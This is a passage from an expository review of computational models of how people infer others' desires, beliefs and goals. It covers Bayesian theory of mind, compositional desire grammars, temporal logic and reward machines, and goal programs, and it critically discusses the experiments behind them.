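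Belief updating also improves the model's fit. In 2011 Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested a version in which the student's initial belief never changed, whatever he saw. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. Because the student could not learn anything at the corner, this version could explain his behavior only with highly implausible initial beliefs.

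BToM also reproduced some finer distinctions in people's judgements. When an animation ended with the student pausing at the corner in view of the Lebanese truck, people took the pause as weak evidence that he had been hoping for something else. When the spot was empty, a pause of the same length gave them no reason to think he wanted one missing truck more than the other.

Beliefs were harder to predict than desires throughout. Baker suggests in his thesis that this is because actions reveal desires more directly than beliefs. For example, a woman who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. Infants can infer goals from actions by about five months, whereas children reason robustly about beliefs only at around four years.

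### Carts that only the agent can see

Observers can also use someone's behaviour to learn about the world. If the student walks behind the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there, and he probably likes it better than the Korean one. Baker and colleagues tested this kind of inference in a second experiment with 176 people recruited online.

This time, participants knew the agent's tastes but couldn't see the food carts. He liked the Afghani cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian. The carts stood to the north, west and east in an unknown order. The Afghani and Burmese carts could each be open or closed, and the Colombian cart was always open, so there were 24 possible worlds. The agent could see only what was in his line of sight, and he kept searching until he found the best open cart.

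In one scenario he looks north, walks west, then returns and eats at the northern cart. He wouldn't have left an open Afghani cart, and he couldn't have eaten at a closed one, so the northern cart is Burmese or Colombian. If it were Colombian, a better cart would still be unexplored in the east and he would have gone to check, so it is Burmese. If the Colombian cart were in the west, the Afghani cart would be in the east, and again he would have gone to check. The Afghani cart must therefore be in the west, and closed. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and BToM produced the same answer.

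A longer path can be less informative. In another scenario, the agent looks north, west and east before returning west. Three arrangements fit this path, depending on which carts are closed, and people's answers were correspondingly less certain.

Across 19 paths, with six arrangements for each, BToM's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.91. The correlation was 0.63 for the model without false beliefs, 0.46 for the model without action costs and 0.61 for the motion heuristic. The intervals around these three lower figures are very wide (0.10 to 0.83 for the heuristic), but all lie below BToM's interval of 0.86 to 0.94. Participants were not asked what the agent believed, but the poor fit of the model without false beliefs suggests that they still took his uncertainty into account.

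### Seven kinds of walk and a rule of thumb

The motion heuristic predicted beliefs in the first experiment almost as well as BToM, at 0.77 against 0.78. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions mostly fall into two clusters, with little variation inside either. This is a defect, but it also means that a single crude distinction, perhaps whether the student went to look, accounts for much of the variation in people's belief ratings. The second experiment provides stronger evidence against the heuristic, which had ten fitted weights in the first experiment and needed 48 new ones for the second, where it still did much worse than BToM. BToM used the same account of seeing, believing and planning in both experiments, and its main fitted parameter was $\beta$.

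BToM's correlation of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than the number of scenarios suggests. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, according to which trucks were there and whether the student looked, returned or went on. BToM did not predict which scenarios within a type would get higher desire ratings. After controlling for type, the correlation was 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero. The experiment therefore tested closer to seven predictions about desires than 73. Baker and colleagues attribute this to people's desire ratings, which barely changed with small differences in the layout and so left little to predict. BToM's predictions also varied about three times as much within types for beliefs as for desires. It predicted some of the finer differences in belief ratings, with a correlation of 0.28 after the same control.

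The analysis also leaves out five of the original 78 scenarios, in which the student took the long way round when a shorter route was better whatever he wanted or believed. The 2011 paper appears to report the same ratings. It also has 78 scenarios and 17 participants, with the same numbers of men and women, and both papers exclude one participant for misunderstanding the instructions. The 2011 plot includes the inefficient walks, which accounted for most of the largest outliers. It leaves out all the animations that stopped at the corner, because many participants had found them confusing, but the 2017 analysis brought these back. The overall fit is similar in both papers, so the exclusions don't seem to create the result. The inefficient walks do show a limit of BToM, which assumes the student knows the map perfectly, while people can suppose he hasn't noticed the shorter route.

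Another objection is that someone watching the student wouldn't work through every combination of beliefs and desires. Baker and colleagues reply that their claim is about what people compute, not how. By joint inference they mean that conclusions about beliefs and desires constrain each other. An observer could get this result in stages, first assuming that the student had no particular expectation, then inferring his desires from his path, and finally using those desires to infer what he had expected. In the made-up example, this shortcut gives a probability of 0.90 that the Mexican truck is his favourite and 0.86 that it is the one he expected. The full calculation gives 0.91 and 0.86. Ratings could hardly distinguish the two methods, which supports the reply but also means that the experiments reveal very little about how people make these inferences.

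The same reply applies to the agent's planning. Finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, but approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states, and Baker and colleagues used such methods in both experiments.

They also concede that BToM does not represent some goals that people would attribute to the student. People might well say that he went round the building because he wanted to see which truck was there. BToM accounts for this behaviour without that goal. It predicts that he will look when looking helps him to eat well, and that he would go to a window in the building instead if it were closer than the corner. BToM also represents a belief only as probabilities over arrangements of trucks, so it cannot express a belief about what someone else believes, or one with logical structure.

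Baker and colleagues respond to the evidence that people often violate expected utility by repeating their earlier point that observers may expect people to be more rational than they are. They add that the violations are compelling because they are so counterintuitive, which suggests that people do have this expectation. This argument supports only a general expectation of rationality, not the particular probabilities that BToM predicts.

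### When watching someone is worth the time

In both food-truck experiments, watching is free and is the observer's only task. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) let people choose between watching someone and finding out for themselves. Participants moved a character around a grid to reach a treasure chest, often behind a coloured barrier. To pass a barrier, they needed an amulet that only one of the wizards of the same colour had. On each turn they could take a step for 3 points or pay 1 point to watch another character take one. Trying a wizard cost 5 points. Unspent points counted towards a cash bonus.

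The other characters had chests of their own to reach, and participants weren't told which. A character who knows where the amulet is will lead the participant to it, but only if its own chest is behind the same kind of barrier. The value of watching therefore depends on the character's goal and belief together. Ying and colleagues infer a joint probability $p_i$ for each combination $i$ of the two, by inverse planning, and use it to calculate the expected cost of watching:

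$$Q = \sum_i p_i\,\big[c\,T_i + C_i\big]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of watching one step, and $T_i$ is the number of steps until the participant would either know which wizard to visit or learn that combination $i$ is wrong. $C_i$ is the cost of finishing the round after that. The participant should watch if $Q$ is lower than the cost of setting off now, and repeat the comparison after every step.

A character can be worth watching for one participant but not for another, depending on how likely it is to need the same amulet as the participant. Suppose the participant would lose 40 points by setting off now, and would lose one point for each step spent watching. If the character needs the same amulet, four steps of watching will reveal the right wizard, and the participant will then lose only 25 more points. If it doesn't, the participant will still lose 40 more after watching. When the probability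 that it needs the same amulet is 0.8, watching has an expected loss of $0.8 \times 29 + 0.2 \times 44 = 32$ points, so it is worthwhile. At a probability of 0.1, the expected loss is 42.5 points, so the participant should set off now.

Ying and colleagues ran four experiments, with 298 people after exclusions, and set the model's parameters in advance instead of fitting them to people's choices. The first experiment had one expert and one chest. The second added more chests, the third added a second expert, and the fourth replaced one expert with a novice who had to try the wizards one by one. Across the four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch each character correlated with participants' averages at 0.90 to 0.95. A version that inferred goals and beliefs but ignored costs tended to predict too much watching. Its correlation in the first experiment was only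 0.06, partly because it predicted that participants would keep watching even when the wizards were close enough to go and ask.

The novice is the closest parallel to the student who turned back. Participants could see the novice visit a wizard but weren't told whether it had received the amulet. If it then headed for another wizard, the first one evidently didn't have the amulet. On a map with few wizards, this narrowed the options quickly, and people preferred to watch the novice even though an expert was available. A rule of copying whoever knows most would wrongly predict that they'd watch the expert. With many wizards, one unsuccessful visit ruled out only a small share of the options, and people did watch the expert.

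The comparison makes reasoning about minds look somewhat more important than the experiments can establish. The version that doesn't infer mental states also can't reconsider during the round, because it decides once at the start and then watches for a fixed number of steps. Its poorer fit (0.66 in the first experiment) could come from either limitation.

In all four experiments, people also watched more than the full model predicted. Ying and colleagues suggest that people were curious or wanted to hedge against having misjudged the other character. The gap may be larger than it appears, because their formula for the cost of setting off alone includes a visit to every wizard who might have the amulet, although a lucky participant could stop at the first. This should make the model overestimate the benefit of watching.

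## Desires built from simpler desires with and, or and then

The student in the food-truck experiments wants one lunch and stops walking when he gets it, so one number for each truck is enough to describe his desires. A separate number for each item is not enough when the value of one thing depends on what a person already has, as when someone wants milk only to put in coffee.

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) describes desires with expressions such as "(tea or coffee) then a scone". In one example, Bob wants breakfast. He can eat at the café near his house, go to a coffee shop out of his way, or cook. If he cooks, he may have to visit the grocery store before his kitchen, but he can pick up the coffee and the milk in either order. Once he has eaten one breakfast, he no longer wants the others.

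### Three desires that a reward per state cannot express

Suppose each state records only where a woman is. Coffee is five steps to her west and milk is five steps to her east, and each step lowers her utility by 1. Coffee with milk is worth 18 to her, and either one alone is worth nothing. Fetching both takes 15 steps and gives her a net utility of 3, so she should go.

A model with a reward per state has to divide the 18 between the two squares. One square then gets at least 9, and she can fetch that item alone for a utility of at least 4. However the 18 is divided, the model predicts that she will stop after one item. For the model to predict that she fetches both, each square needs a reward above 10. But then it also predicts that she would walk 20 steps to a shop that sells coffee and milk together, which is more than the drink is worth to her.

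"Tea or coffee, but not both" fails for a different reason. Suppose she passes a teapot and then a coffee pot, and can take or leave each. Write $r_T$ and $r_C$ for the rewards. The two behaviours she finds acceptable, tea alone and coffee alone, have the same combined reward as the two she doesn't:

$$r_T + r_C = (r_T + r_C) + 0$$

Taking both and taking neither therefore cannot both be worse than each acceptable option. The maze models avoid this problem for a simple "tea or coffee" desire by ending the walk at the first goal the agent reaches, but this prevents it from going on to have a scone.

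If the desire is "exercise, then bathe", rewards at the gym and the bath add up to the same total in either order. Discounting makes the order matter a little because an earlier reward counts for more, but bathing first would still earn most of the total when it should earn nothing.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of paths. For each, they proved that reward functions that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state cannot express some tasks. One of their examples has the same form as the teapot and the coffee pot. Another is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only a position, so the state doesn't record the direction the agent has been going.

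*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these are counter-examples and don't give general conditions for when a reward function exists. However, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that decides whether one exists for any particular task of these kinds in a finite environment. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed with a reward function.

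Their result depends on how the modeller describes the state. If the state recorded whether she had exercised, it would capture the order, just as the earlier record of whether she had posted her letter did. Temporal logic and reward machines are systematic ways to specify such tasks.

Another of their theorems, which matters more for predicting people, shows that a task can be expressible with a reward function in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. An observer who learns what the woman wants in one kitchen hopes to use that to predict what she will do in another. "Coffee and milk" describes the same desire in both kitchens, but the rewards that produce the right behaviour in one may produce the wrong behaviour in the other.

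Economists have long had a way to write "coffee with milk", which is to assign utility to bundles of goods. For goods that someone needs in a fixed proportion, with $A$ units of one and $B$ of the other, the utility is

$$u(A,B) = \min\big(\alpha A,\,(1-\alpha)B\big)$$

so extra milk adds nothing once the coffee has run out. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, tested whether people attribute such preferences to others. They told 480 participants about one choice that somebody had made between two bundles, such as packages with different numbers of days on a beach and on a cruise, and asked which of two new bundles the person should take. Participants treated goods that work only together, like bicycle frames and wheels, differently from the rest. They did not seem to distinguish goods that can replace each other from goods that are best in a mixture but still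 useful alone. Simple rules, such as picking the bundle with most of the preferred good, fit the answers about as well as the utility functions did.

Bundles have no order, so they cannot express "exercise, then bathe". The formula that Bergen and colleagues used for goods that can replace each other adds up their quantities, which makes a second cherry soda as valuable as the first. But a second breakfast is less valuable to Bob than the first.

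### From an expression to a path

The grammar of Velez-Ginorio and colleagues builds a desire $D$ with four rules:

$$D \to \text{goal} \;\mid\; (D \text{ and } D) \;\mid\; (D \text{ or } D) \;\mid\; (D \text{ then } D)$$

A goal here means reaching one location. Each $D$ on the right can be a goal or another compound desire, so expressions can be arbitrarily long. The approach comes from models of concept learning, which combine simple concepts with logical operators.

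The prior gives longer expressions a lower probability. Velez-Ginorio (2021), in *Compositional desires as compositional programs*, a master's thesis at MIT that develops the model further, gives an explicit form:

$$P(D) \propto e^{-\lambda\,O(D)}$$

$O(D)$ is the number of times a grammar rule is applied to build the expression. It is 1 for a single goal, 3 for "A or B" and 5 for "A then (B or C)".

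A prior can give each long expression less weight than each short one and still give long expressions more weight in total, because there are so many of them. With three locations, the grammar produces 3 expressions with no operator, 27 with one and 486 with two, counting redundant ones like "A or A". If each added operator halves the weight, these groups have total weights of 3, 13.5 and 121.5. The total over all lengths is finite only if each added operator divides the weight by at least 36. With a weaker penalty, the result depends partly on where the modeller stops listing expressions. Both versions of the model list candidates from the simplest upwards and stop at some point.

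The next step turns a desire into all the intentions that would satisfy it. Someone who wants "((coffee and milk) or tea) then a scone" has three possible intentions:

- tea, scone
- coffee, milk, scone
- milk, coffee, scone

The utility of an intention $I$ is the reward for satisfying the desire minus the cost of reaching each of its goals in order. The agent chooses between intentions by the softmax rule:

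$$P(I \mid D) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,U(I)\big)}{\sum_{I'} \exp\big(\beta\,U(I')\big)}$$

All the intentions satisfy the same desire and earn the same reward, so the reward cancels out of the fraction and only their costs affect the choice. The model also has no option of doing nothing, so an observer can infer from a path what somebody wants but not how much they want it. BToM instead infers how strongly somebody wants single outcomes.

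Suppose the three intentions have costs of 4, 6 and 7, in the order listed, and $\beta = 1$. The agent chooses tea with probability 0.84. If a queue for tea adds 5 to its cost, that probability drops to 0.04, and the agent most likely gets the coffee, then the milk, then the scone. An observer who allows "or" in a desire can attribute the change to the queue, whereas one who allows only one goal per desire would have to conclude that the agent had changed its mind about tea.

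The agent then plans a route to each goal in turn, as under the subgoal prior. One MDP per location is enough for every desire in the grammar, however long. If the modeller instead added memory to the state, recording which of ten objects the agent has collected would take 1,024 copies of the map. But expanding desires into intentions can also require a lot of computation, because there are more than 3.6 million orders in which to collect ten objects. The expansion reduces computation most for short desires, which the prior is also meant to favour.

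The observer sees only the path $A$, and adds up the ways in which the desire could have led to it:

$$P(A \mid D) = \sum_{I} P(A \mid I)\,P(I \mid D)$$

A desire that permits many intentions spreads its probability over all of them, so it gives less to any particular path than a desire that permits only that path, unless the path is much easier than the others. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior, as in the earlier models.

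### A visit to A and then to C

In one trial of Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' experiment, the agent visits location A and then location C, the two locations closest to its starting point. Both are equally far from that point. The researchers compare three desires that would explain this path. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from their model.

"A then C" and "A and C" are equally long, so each gets a relative prior of 1. "(A or B) then C" has one more operator and gets 0.5. Under "A then C", only one intention is possible, so the likelihood is 1. "A and C" permits two equally efficient orders, so the observed order, A first and then C, has a likelihood of 0.5. Under "(A or B) then C", the agent could have gone to B first, but A was more convenient, so the observed path has a likelihood of 0.8.

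| Desire | Relative prior | Likelihood | Posterior, one day | Posterior, same path on two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then C | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| (A or B) then C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The second day changes the posteriors because the agent chooses its intention again that day. If it wanted A and C in any order, it would repeat the same order only half the time. If the agent chose an order once and kept to it out of habit, the second day would add no information, and the posteriors would stay at 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21. An observer therefore has to make some assumption about habits before treating repetition as evidence that the order matters.

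Repeated observations in the same layout are slow to rule out "(A or B) then C", since an agent with this desire has little reason to visit B while A is more convenient. Changing the layout is more informative. Suppose B is more convenient on the second day, so an agent with this desire would choose A with probability only 0.2. If the agent still goes to A and then C, and the other likelihoods stay the same, the three posteriors become 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06.

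The grammar allows more than one expression for some desires, which also affects the priors. "A and C" means the same as "C and A", but "A then C" does not mean the same as "C then A". If the observer added up the priors of all equivalent expressions, "A and C" and "(A or B) then C" would each count twice. The posteriors after one day would be 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29, and the preference for "A then C" would disappear. A modeller who wants a prior over desires rather than expressions has to merge the duplicates first.

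### Nineteen maps and three ratings each

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues recruited 33 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 19 pictures of an agent's path on a map with three locations. Eight of the pictures showed one day and eleven showed two. For each picture, participants rated three possible desires from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely"). Each desire was an English description of one of the model's expressions, and two coders who had not seen the expressions translated every description back correctly.

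The model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. The alternative model had the same grammar and prior on length, but a simpler likelihood, which was 1 if the path satisfied the desire and 0 otherwise. Its correlation was 0.80. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.009 to 0.18, so the advantage is statistically reliable but could be very small.

The two models make different predictions in the trial with A and C. With the illustrative priors, the alternative gives the three desires probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, however many times the agent repeats the path. It cannot assign "A then C" a higher probability than "A and C", because the path satisfies both. Participants favored "A then C", and more strongly when the agent had taken the same path on two days. The full model reproduced both results.

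Both models in the experiment include the grammar, so comparing them supports graded choice among intentions but not the grammar over simple goals. Participants gave sensible ratings to "A then (B or C)", which shows that they understand such a desire. They only rated desires that the experimenters had written, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have thought of it themselves.

According to the 2017 paper, the candidates were the three desires that were most probable under the full model. If people favoured an explanation outside those three, the correlation would not have reflected it. In a later account of what appears to be the same experiment, also with 33 participants and 19 pictures, Velez-Ginorio says that the candidates came from the top three of both models, which would weaken this objection. The correlations in that account are 0.91 and 0.71, with intervals that do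 not overlap. The two descriptions of the procedure are hard to reconcile, and the choice of candidates could affect how well either model appears to do.

The selection of paths also favoured a model that assumes efficient agents with stable desires. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues began with 27 possible two-day pairs of paths and removed ten because they violated rational action. For example, an agent might go to the farthest location one day and a nearer one the next, but no desire that lasts for both days would make both trips efficient. An observer who saw such a pair might well conclude that the agent had changed its mind, as participants did in the maze experiments.

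The agents also knew everything about their environment, so an agent that went to A always expected to find what it wanted there. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a grammar could describe beliefs too, since people think things like "my laptop is in my backpack or at home". They don't claim that "and", "or" and "then" are the operators people actually use, and they name "if", "any" and "not" as likely additions. They add that different operators may need different priors, depending on how hard each one is to grasp and how often it helps to explain behaviour. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) represents goals as scoring programs, and classes even Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' model among those with "much simpler objectives", such as reaching one or more locations.

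### The same desires as programs

In 2021, Velez-Ginorio rewrote the model as a small programming language named Act, whose programs are desires. Running a program produces a list of intentions and then, through an MDP, a series of steps. Formal rules specify each stage, so other researchers can see exactly what an expression means.

The rules also determine the sense in which desires are compositional, that is, in which the meaning of the whole is a function of the meanings of its parts. In an example from the thesis, someone starts in the bottom left corner of a square room and wants an object in the top left corner, then one in the top right. They go up and then across, whereas someone who wanted only the second object would go straight to it along the diagonal. Joining the routes for each object alone doesn't give the route for "first, then second", so desires don't combine at the level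 of actions. They do combine at the level of intentions, because the list for "first, then second" is one list followed by the other. An observer who has memorised how someone gets to each place therefore still has to plan to predict a trip to both.

Act has no basic rule for "and", so it defines "A and B" as "(A then B) or (B then A)". This allows every possible order when A and B are single goals, but not when there are three goals. "Coffee and (milk and sugar)" expands to only four of the six possible orders, because coffee can come first or last but not between the other two. Picking up milk, then coffee, then sugar would therefore not satisfy this desire in Act, although that order seems to fit the 2017 paper's description, in which intentions are all the sequences that satisfy a desire.

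The definition could also affect the prior. Written out, "A and C" uses seven rules and "A then C" only three. If every two extra rules halve the prior, as in the illustrative example, "A and C" starts at 0.25 instead of 1. Its posterior after one day falls from 0.26 to 0.08, below that of "(A or B) then C", which reverses the 2017 model's ranking of the two. The prior would have to count "and" as a single rule, despite its definition, to avoid this. Velez-Ginorio recognises the general point that changing the syntax changes the prior and therefore the judgements, and sees this as a way to choose between languages by experiment.

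Two new experiments had 30 participants each. The first used 16 pictures, with or without a wall in the middle, of a path that stopped a third, half or two thirds of the way to its last destination. The wall matters because a step that leads directly to C on an open map may be a detour on a map with a wall. The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.96.

The alternative model needed a new likelihood here, because an unfinished path satisfies no desire and the old rule would have given every desire a probability of zero. The new likelihood ruled out desires that didn't fit what the agent had already done, and otherwise largely ignored the costs of intentions and actions. The model reached only 0.50. For example, when the agent had visited B and was walking towards C, the model still gave "B then A" a high rating, while participants gave it a low one.

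In the thesis's other new experiment, participants inferred procedures instead of desires. The experiment follows up a remark in the 2017 paper that the structure of a desire often comes from how the world works. Someone who wants to shoot a water gun has to fill the tank, pump air and press the trigger in that order, so an observer can learn how water guns work by watching. Participants watched a worker visit machines in one or two rooms of a factory and judged how to maintain the factory. Some machines were in different places in the second room. If the worker took a longer route there to reach machine B first, the order was probably part of the procedure.

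The model again correlated with people's ratings at 0.96, across 20 pictures. The alternative's correlation was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, so beating it shows little except that people pay attention to detours. The cover story also removed an ambiguity that observers face elsewhere. Someone who always goes to B before A may have to or may prefer to, and Act uses the same expression for both. Watching several people would help, because a requirement of the machines should affect all of them, whereas a preference may belong to one.

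Velez-Ginorio doubts how much behavioural experiments can establish by themselves, comparing them to trying to understand a laptop without looking inside, and calls for theories that make predictions about the brain. Such theories may be necessary to learn how people carry out these inferences, but a simpler behavioural comparison could still test whether people need the grammar. Neither new experiment made that comparison, because the alternative model again had the same grammar as Act in both.

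Baker and colleagues' subgoal prior would be a suitable rival model, because it has an equivalent of "then" but not of "or". Suppose that A and C change places from day to day and the agent always goes to the nearer one, which lowers its cost by 2. If $\beta = 1$, an observer who attributes "A or C" to the agent expects this with probability 0.88 each day. An observer who thinks the agent picks a new goal at random every morning, with even odds, expects it with probability 0.5. After five such days, the evidence favours "A or C" by about 17 to 1. If people's ratings shifted in the same way, that would be evidence that they see the choice between A and C as part of the agent's desire.

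## Goals and beliefs written as logical formulas and programs

Suppose the woman with the letter knows she will miss the mail collection if she stops at the café first. She wants to visit the mailbox, stay out of the café until she has done so, and finish at home. She doesn't mind whether she has a coffee on the way back.

The 2017 grammar of "and", "or" and "then" can express "mailbox then home", but that expression doesn't mention the café. The model plans the shortest route to each goal in turn, so if the shortest route to the mailbox runs through the café, it predicts that she will take it. The grammar has no "not", no "if" (as in taking the bus if it rains), and no operator such as "always" or "until" for a condition that must hold over time. It can count only by listing alternatives, so "any three of these ten shops" requires listing 120 combinations. A path also either satisfies an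 expression or doesn't, so posting the letter but missing the last bus home counts the same as never setting out.

### Formulas about a whole walk

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". $\mathbf{F}\,p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later step, and $\mathbf{G}\,p$ means that it is true at every step from now on. $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ means that $q$ becomes true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before it. In this notation, the woman wants

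$$\neg\text{café}\;\,\mathbf{U}\;\,(\text{mailbox} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{home})$$

She must not be in the café at any step before she reaches the mailbox, and she must get home afterwards. The walk ends when she gets home.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) infers formulas of this kind from behaviour. It treats a task as a set of acceptable paths and gives a reward of 1 to any path in the set and 0 to any other. Two tasks can then be combined without further assumptions, because "both" is the overlap of the two sets and "either" is their union. Rewards for individual states are harder to combine, because the result of adding them depends on their relative sizes and on the discount factor.

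Rewards assigned to individual states can also fail when the map changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues applied a standard IRL method to an agent that recharged on yellow tiles and avoided red lava tiles. The learned rewards produced safe behaviour on the original map, but when the researchers removed one charging tile, the path with the highest discounted reward led through the lava.

To score a formula $\varphi$, they compare the agent with someone who acts at random. Let $\bar\varphi$ be the probability that the agent satisfies the formula and $\tilde\varphi$ the probability that random actions do. Relative to random behaviour, the likelihood of a path $\xi$ is

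$$\frac{P(\xi \mid \varphi)}{P(\xi \mid \text{random})} = \begin{cases} \bar\varphi/\tilde\varphi & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ (1-\bar\varphi)/(1-\tilde\varphi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a random walker completes "mailbox then home" with probability 0.10, but does so without entering the café too early with probability only 0.02, because the café is on the way. If the woman always achieves what she wants, each walk that satisfies the full desire favours it over "mailbox then home" by 5 to 1. If the café is across town, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so her staying out of it is almost no evidence that she meant to avoid it.

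In their test, a robot already had the task of recharging without touching lava, and it had to learn one more rule from five demonstrations: after stepping in water, dry off before recharging. The algorithm picked this rule from 930 candidates. This was a single test on one small map, and the researchers wrote the grammar that generated the candidates.

The likelihood depends on whether a path satisfies the formula, not on how much effort the agent made. Any two successful walks on the same map are therefore equally strong evidence for the full desire, even if the woman went far out of her way to avoid the café on one of them. In inverse planning, that detour would be strong evidence. To use it, the observer needs a planner that can handle the formula. An ordinary MDP planner cannot, because the right action depends on where she has been.

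### Adding a memory to the state

Including the whole history in the state would remedy this, but ten steps in four possible directions already give more than a million histories. While the woman is out, her desire depends only on whether she has posted the letter.

A reward machine stores only the part of the past that affects the reward. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define it as a finite set of machine states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a rule for what reward to give. They designed it so that a reinforcement learning program can use the structure of its reward. For the woman, the machine needs two states during the walk and two more for the ways the walk can end.

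| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter not posted | enters café | failed (end) | 0 |
| Letter not posted | reaches mailbox | letter posted | 0 |
| Letter posted | reaches home | finished (end) | 20 |

Any other event leaves the machine in the same state. After posting, the café has no effect.

The planner then works with pairs $\langle s,u \rangle$, where $s$ is her position and $u$ is the machine's state. Write $L(s,a,s')$ for the events that occur when action $a$ takes her from $s$ to $s'$, and $\delta_u$ for the machine's transition rule. The probability of moving from one pair to another is

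$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle,a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u,\,L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

until the machine reaches an end state. This is an ordinary MDP. The reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so standard planning methods apply. On a maze of 153 squares, like the one in the first experiment of Baker and colleagues, the planner has to consider 306 pairs plus the endings.

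Suppose home is two steps west of where she starts. The mailbox is to the east, three steps away through the café or five steps round it, and each step costs 1. Before she has posted the letter, her best plan is to go round the café to the mailbox, come back through the café and continue home, which takes ten steps and leaves a utility of 10. If she has already posted the letter and stands on the same starting square, home is two steps away and her utility is 18. Her best first step is east before posting the letter and west afterwards, and a planner whose state included only her position could not represent this difference.

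If she wanted only "mailbox then home", the detour would lower her utility by 2, so with $\beta = 1$ she would take it with probability 0.12. With the full desire, she is almost certain to take it. Seeing her take the detour therefore favours the full desire by about 8 to 1. If the two routes were equally long, the same choice would favour it by only 2 to 1.

An observer who arrives late doesn't know the machine's state. Someone who first sees the woman walking into the café can't tell whether she has already posted the letter or never cared about doing that first. In a dynamic Bayesian network, the machine's state would be another hidden variable to infer, with an arrow to her action.

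Reward machines can express conditions and loops as well as sequences, but because they have a fixed number of states, they cannot represent a rule that depends on an unlimited count, such as "return as many bottles as you took". *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes machines based on pushdown automata, which add a stack for storage to a finite-state machine.

### Programs that compute a score

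The reward machine in the table treats every failure alike. If the woman absent-mindedly walks into the café before posting the letter, she gets no reward for the rest of the day. Under the model she then has no reason to go on to the mailbox, although most people would still post the letter.

A program can give credit for partial success. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) represents a goal as a list of conditions to track and a rule that turns them into a score. Because the score ranks outcomes, such a program describes a desire in the sense defined earlier. The woman's program might give 5 points for posting the letter and 10 for getting home afterwards, and subtract 3 for entering the café before posting it.

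| Walk | LTL formula | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| mailbox, café, home | satisfied | 15 |
| café, mailbox, home | not satisfied | 12 |
| mailbox, café | not satisfied | 5 |
| café, home | not satisfied | −3 |

A reward machine could assign these scores too, with a third state to ensure that she loses the 3 points only once. Programs are more convenient when the score involves arithmetic or ranges over objects, as in "two points for every box you knock over".

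People invent desires of this kind. Davidson and colleagues asked participants to make up games in a virtual child's bedroom and translated the 98 resulting games into programs. They broke the programs into small pieces, such as "the agent holds an object", and counted how often each piece appeared. The five most common pieces accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, and the top three together describe throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the 126 different pieces appeared only once. A grammar suits this mix of frequent reuse and occasional novelty because it can build a new goal from familiar parts.

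After the bedroom study of how people create goals, Davidson and colleagues turned to inferring goals in a 2025 study that used a two-dimensional game modelled on *Angry Birds*. The player sets the power and angle of a single shot, then watches the ball bounce among bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. Participants explored each of five levels, invented a goal for it, described the goal in words and assigned points. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in the top bin and 5 for clearing the conveyor belts without touching a portal, and deducted 5 for hitting the portal. Participants then demonstrated each goal with at least six shots. After exclusions, 394 goals remained. A language model drafted translations of the goals into programs, which the researchers checked and corrected.

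The researchers then had a model infer the goal behind one participant's shots, choosing from two to eight goals that people had created for the same level. The model simulated all 36,000 combinations of power and angle and computed each one's score under each goal. It then spread the scores slightly over neighbouring shots, so that a near miss still counted as evidence, and converted them into probabilities with the softmax rule. The model chose the goal that made the whole set of shots most probable.

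On 354 goals with enough usable demonstrations, the method did better than chance with every number of options. With four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, it beat chance in both versions of all five levels. Davidson and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say it is far from perfect. On goals held out from fitting, the average log-likelihood was −9.609 per shot, against about −10.49 for shots chosen at random, so a typical shot was only about 2.4 times as probable under the model as under random play.

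Some of the difficulty arises because participants often missed. They may also have chosen to show a range of outcomes instead of repeating their best shot, while the model treats every shot as an attempt at a high score.

The study provides weaker evidence about theory of mind than about the usefulness of the programs. No human observers tried to infer the goals, so there are no human judgements to compare with the model's. The correct goal was always among the options, and the prior over them was flat. The model used the programs only to calculate scores, so two programs that gave every shot the same score would be interchangeable, even if their structures were very different. Each attempt consisted of one decision, so the model never had to plan a sequence of actions.

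### Statements about what someone believes

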